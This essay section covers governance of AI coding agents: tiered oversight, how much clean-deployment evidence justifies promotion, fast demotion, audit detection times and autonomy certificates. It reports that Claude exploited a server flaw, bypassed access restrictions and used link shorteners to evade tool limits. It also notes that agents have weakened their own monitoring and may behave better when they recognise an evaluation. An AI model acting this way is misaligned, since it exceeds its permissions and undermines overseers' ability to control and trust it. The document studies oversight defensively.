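The schemes differ in what they require at each step. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) requires evidence of competence on the particular skill and a recorded human authorisation for each promotion. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording what coding agents do and on what evidence, sets a test for each level, applied separately to each class of task. It also requires that, before an agent may merge and deploy code unattended, the system can automatically revoke that permission if results get worse. This is sensible because a company that can't withdraw a permission quickly should be slower to grant it.

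*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), an architecture for agents that repair computer networks, adds a top level at which the agent refines its own procedures. This is hard to combine with a trust level tied to a version, because each rewrite makes the agent a new version and the company has to work out again how much of the old record still applies.

### Twenty clean deployments

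Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, puts a number on promotion. The GAIE framework, named after the paper's title, is for banks and other regulated businesses whose AI agents write code. It sorts each coding task by four features:

- whether the code affects a function that a regulator wants people to oversee;
- how directly it affects customers;
- whether the company can undo it without harming them;
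- how sensitive the data is.

The features determine which of three tiers the task belongs to. The last column adds the pump manufacturer's tasks, assuming the company treats the overpressure stop as a function that people must oversee.

| Tier | Tasks | What people do | Pump example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functions that need human oversight | Approve the approach before the agent writes code, then approve release | Overpressure code |
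| 2 | Code that customers use directly, or code behind it that involves personal data or cannot be undone | Approve release | Operator display |
| 3 | Everything else | Step in if monitoring shows a problem | Test scripts |

Kang argues that increasing any of the risks never leads to lighter oversight. The published rules don't quite achieve this, because they assign all code that customers use directly to Tier 2 before the step that checks for connections to a Tier 1 function. An internal script one step away from the overpressure code would go to Tier 1, while a display change just as close to it would go to Tier 2. The rules can also assign an irreversible internal task, such as a script that overwrites the bench's calibration records, to Tier 3. The company could fix both problems by checking for connections first and adding a rule for irreversible internal work.

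A task can move to a lighter tier after at least 20 consecutive deployments without anomalies, if reviewers have rejected less than 5 per cent of the work and the compliance department agrees. Twenty deployments without a failure rule out only failure rates above 13.9 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, by the zero-failure bound. A tool that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of completing 20 deployments without a failure.

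The chance of passing eventually is much higher. If the count restarts after each fault, a tool that fails 5 per cent of the time will complete 20 clean deployments in a row after about 36 deployments on average, and one that fails 14 per cent of the time after about 139. A human reviewer also approves each deployment at Tiers 1 and 2, so a clean run there is partly due to the reviewer.

Twenty clean results may still be enough for some work. If a broken test script costs 100 in wasted time and a review costs 60, autonomous use is cheaper than review even at a failure rate of 13.9 per cent. For the display, where an uncaught fault costs 50,000, the company needs about 1,490 clean results. The compliance department should ask for more than 20, but Kang's rule does not specify how many. The company can work out the number for each kind of task from the cost of a fault.

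Kang estimates that GAIE preserves 84 to 97 per cent of the speed of unsupervised agents. The estimate is based on assumed figures and uses no data from real use. The central estimate assumes that 70 per cent of tasks are in Tier 3 and run at 98 per cent of full speed, 20 per cent are in Tier 2 at 85 per cent, and 10 per cent are in Tier 1 at 55 per cent. Together these give 91 per cent. For a company with 50 per cent of its work in Tier 1, 30 per cent in Tier 2 and 20 per cent in Tier 3, the same formula gives 73 per cent.

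GAIE moves a task back to heavier oversight immediately after an anomaly or a security incident. It does the same when regulations change, the scope grows, or the code gains a new connection to a Tier 1 function. These last three changes call for heavier oversight even if the tool has done nothing wrong, because the old evidence no longer covers the work.

### Why raising should be slow and lowering fast

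A fault carries more information than a success. Suppose the company wants to know whether its tool fails on 0.1 per cent of changes or on 5 per cent. A faulty change is 50 times as likely at the higher rate, but a clean change is only about 1.05 times as likely at the lower rate, so it takes about 78 clean changes to outweigh a single fault.

The two mistakes also have unequal costs. In the display example, wrongly letting a tool work alone cost 836 per change, while supervising a good one unnecessarily cost 45. The company can also correct a needless restriction next month, but it may not be able to recall a fault.

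In *The Digital Apprentice*, promoting a skill requires a person's approval, but the system demotes it automatically when quality falls. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* describes a similar *circuit breaker* for each category of incident, which lowers the agent's level if its failure rate in that category exceeds a limit within a set period. A run of human overrides also triggers a review.

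*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a rule with different thresholds for raising and lowering authority. At each interval it calculates a score,

0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk,

and uses it to place the agent on one of six levels. The weights and thresholds are design choices that nobody has calibrated against real outcomes, and the levels have no concrete permissions attached. Separate thresholds are a good idea, since they stop a tool near the boundary from switching back and forth. The weighted sum is more doubtful, because a rise of 0.4 in trust cancels a rise of 1 in risk. For the overpressure code, the company would need a hard limit that no score can override.

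A company can also lower a tool's trust level too quickly. A tool that fails on 0.2 per cent of display changes is just good enough for autonomous use, and at 100 changes a week it will produce a fault about every five weeks. If it lost its permission after each fault and had to complete 1,490 clean changes to regain it, each attempt would have only a 5 per cent chance of success. The company would in effect have banned a tool it had judged acceptable. Engineers who like the tool might also stop reporting small faults.

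A better response to an ordinary fault is a temporary return to supervised use. Engineers review the next 100 changes before they take effect, and the company restores autonomous use if they find no more than one fault. If the engineers find every fault, this rule wrongly withholds autonomous use from a tool with a 0.2 per cent failure rate about 2 per cent of the time, and wrongly restores it to a tool with a 5 per cent failure rate about 4 per cent of the time. Some events, such as a missing alarm or an attempt to edit files outside the scope, should end permission for autonomous use without this trial.

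The company also needs reviewers it can call on if it lowers the tool's trust level. Reviewing 100 changes at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours. If the display reviewers moved to other projects when the tool began to work alone, the company will have to slow the tool down, or an overloaded engineer will approve changes without reading them. The company should therefore name the reviewers before it raises the level.

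### How long an audit takes to notice

Lowering the trust level quickly only helps if somebody notices the problem. Suppose the tool makes 100 display changes a week in autonomous use, and an engineer audits one in twenty, chosen at random. If the failure rate then rises to 5 per cent, the tool makes about five faulty changes a week. The audit finds one about every four weeks on average, by which time about 20 have gone out.

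The figure of 20 does not depend on the failure rate. Each faulty change has a one in twenty chance of being audited, so on average the twentieth is the first one found. If the failure rate had risen only to 1 per cent, the same number of faulty changes would go out, but over 20 weeks. The figure does depend on the engineer recognising the fault. If the engineer recognises only 60 per cent of the faults in audited changes, about 33 faulty changes will go out, over nearly seven weeks at the higher failure rate.

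Four weeks is also only an average. The engineer audits 20 changes in that time, so the chance of finding nothing is 36 per cent, the same as for Kang's 20 deployments.

| Share audited | Average time to find a fault | Faulty changes sent out by then | Time for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in twenty | 4 weeks | 20 | 12 weeks |
| One in ten | 2 weeks | 10 | 6 weeks |
| One in five | 1 week | 5 | 3 weeks |

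Auditing more is the simplest way to shorten the delay. At 60 per audit, auditing one in five instead of one in twenty costs 900 more a week, or about 47,000 a year. With the extra audits, the company sends out 15 fewer faulty changes each time the failure rate rises like this, which saves 750,000 at the earlier figure of 50,000 each. The extra audits save more than they cost if such a rise happens more than about once in 16 years.

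The company can also find faults sooner with the same number of audits by concentrating them on the changes most likely to be faulty. Suppose ten of the 100 weekly changes affect alarm logic, and those ten include all five faulty changes. Five audits spread over all 100 changes have a 23 per cent chance of finding a fault in the first week, while five audits of alarm changes alone would almost certainly find one. Some audits still have to cover the other changes, because the company may be wrong about where the faults are.

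Failure rates are most likely to change when the vendor updates the model, so engineers could also examine each of the first 59 changes after an update. If the tool failed on 5 per cent of changes, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault within the week, by which time about three faulty changes would have gone out. Better still, the company could run the new version on 100 old changes that a script can check. At the same failure rate, the script would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure before the tool does any real work.

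Automatic tests give a further signal. If they stop half of the tool's faulty changes, they block five for every five that reach the display each week. The company would see more blocked changes within days, without auditing anything, though only for the kinds of fault that the tests can detect. Holding finished changes for a few weeks before release lets the company withdraw many of the faulty ones before a customer sees them, though it doesn't speed up the audit.

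AI agents have weakened their own monitoring, so the logs, the random selection and the switch that lowers the tool's trust level must all run where the tool cannot change them.

### Permissions that companies have changed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude should not have taken. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its tool for fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

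*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The company withdrew this permission without waiting for serious harm, and it restricted a whole category of work instead of blocking only the sites involved. Evaluations without the live web are less like real use, so they give weaker evidence about it.

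Anthropic has also automated part of the response. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The pump manufacturer could respond in the same way to any command that would reach a bench with a pump under pressure.

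Accounts conflict over what Amazon changed after a series of outages. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported in March 2026 that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools were false.

Amazon has confirmed a different rule at AWS, its cloud-computing business, which introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" after an outage in December 2025 that affected one AWS service in one region. Amazon blamed the outage on misconfigured access controls, not on AI, but an employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. A company enforcing such a rule would have to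 answer both questions.

Amazon reportedly tightened control over code changes to its shopping site for 90 days after outages. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites accounts of internal documents that describe extra approvals, fuller documentation and automated checks for critical changes to about 335 important retail systems. Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in one of the outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a senior vice president had written that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

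Amazon maintains that none of the outages involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If so, a rule about AI-written code would not have prevented it, because a person made the mistake after reading the tool's answer. The reported reset would have been more likely to prevent it, since it covered changes to critical systems regardless of who wrote them. The reset also had an end date, after which managers would have to decide what to keep.

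### Autonomy certificates

An outside body could do part of this work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. To get one, a developer would give a third party a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent stays within that level. The third party would run its own private evaluations. The certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew it if any of these changed, though a minor change might need only a quick review.

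Such a body would first have to certify that the agent asks for approval when it should. An agent at the approver level is meant to stop before every consequential action, so an agent that sometimes fails to recognise one is working at a higher level than it is certified for. To support a claim that the agent fails to stop in less than 1 per cent of these situations, the evaluators would need 299 varied situations in which it stopped every time. They would also need some reason to think that the agent did not behave better because it recognised that it was being evaluated.

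The environment is a harder problem. When the pump manufacturer connects the agent to its bench controller and adds its own instructions, it changes two things the certificate covers. Most engineering customers would make similar changes. A certificate would therefore apply mainly to the vendor's demonstration unless it listed the changes a customer may make without invalidating it, with evidence for each.

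A ceiling on autonomy also does not show how often the work is wrong. To support a trust level, a certificate would have to name the kind of task, give an upper limit on the failure rate, with a confidence level, and list the checks in place during the evaluation. An evaluator could establish all of this on standard tasks, but could not measure how many faults the customer's reviewers catch or how much harm a fault would do in the customer's product. For example, a certificate might show that an agent always asks before it opens a valve, but only the pump manufacturer can find out whether its engineers check the pressure before they approve.
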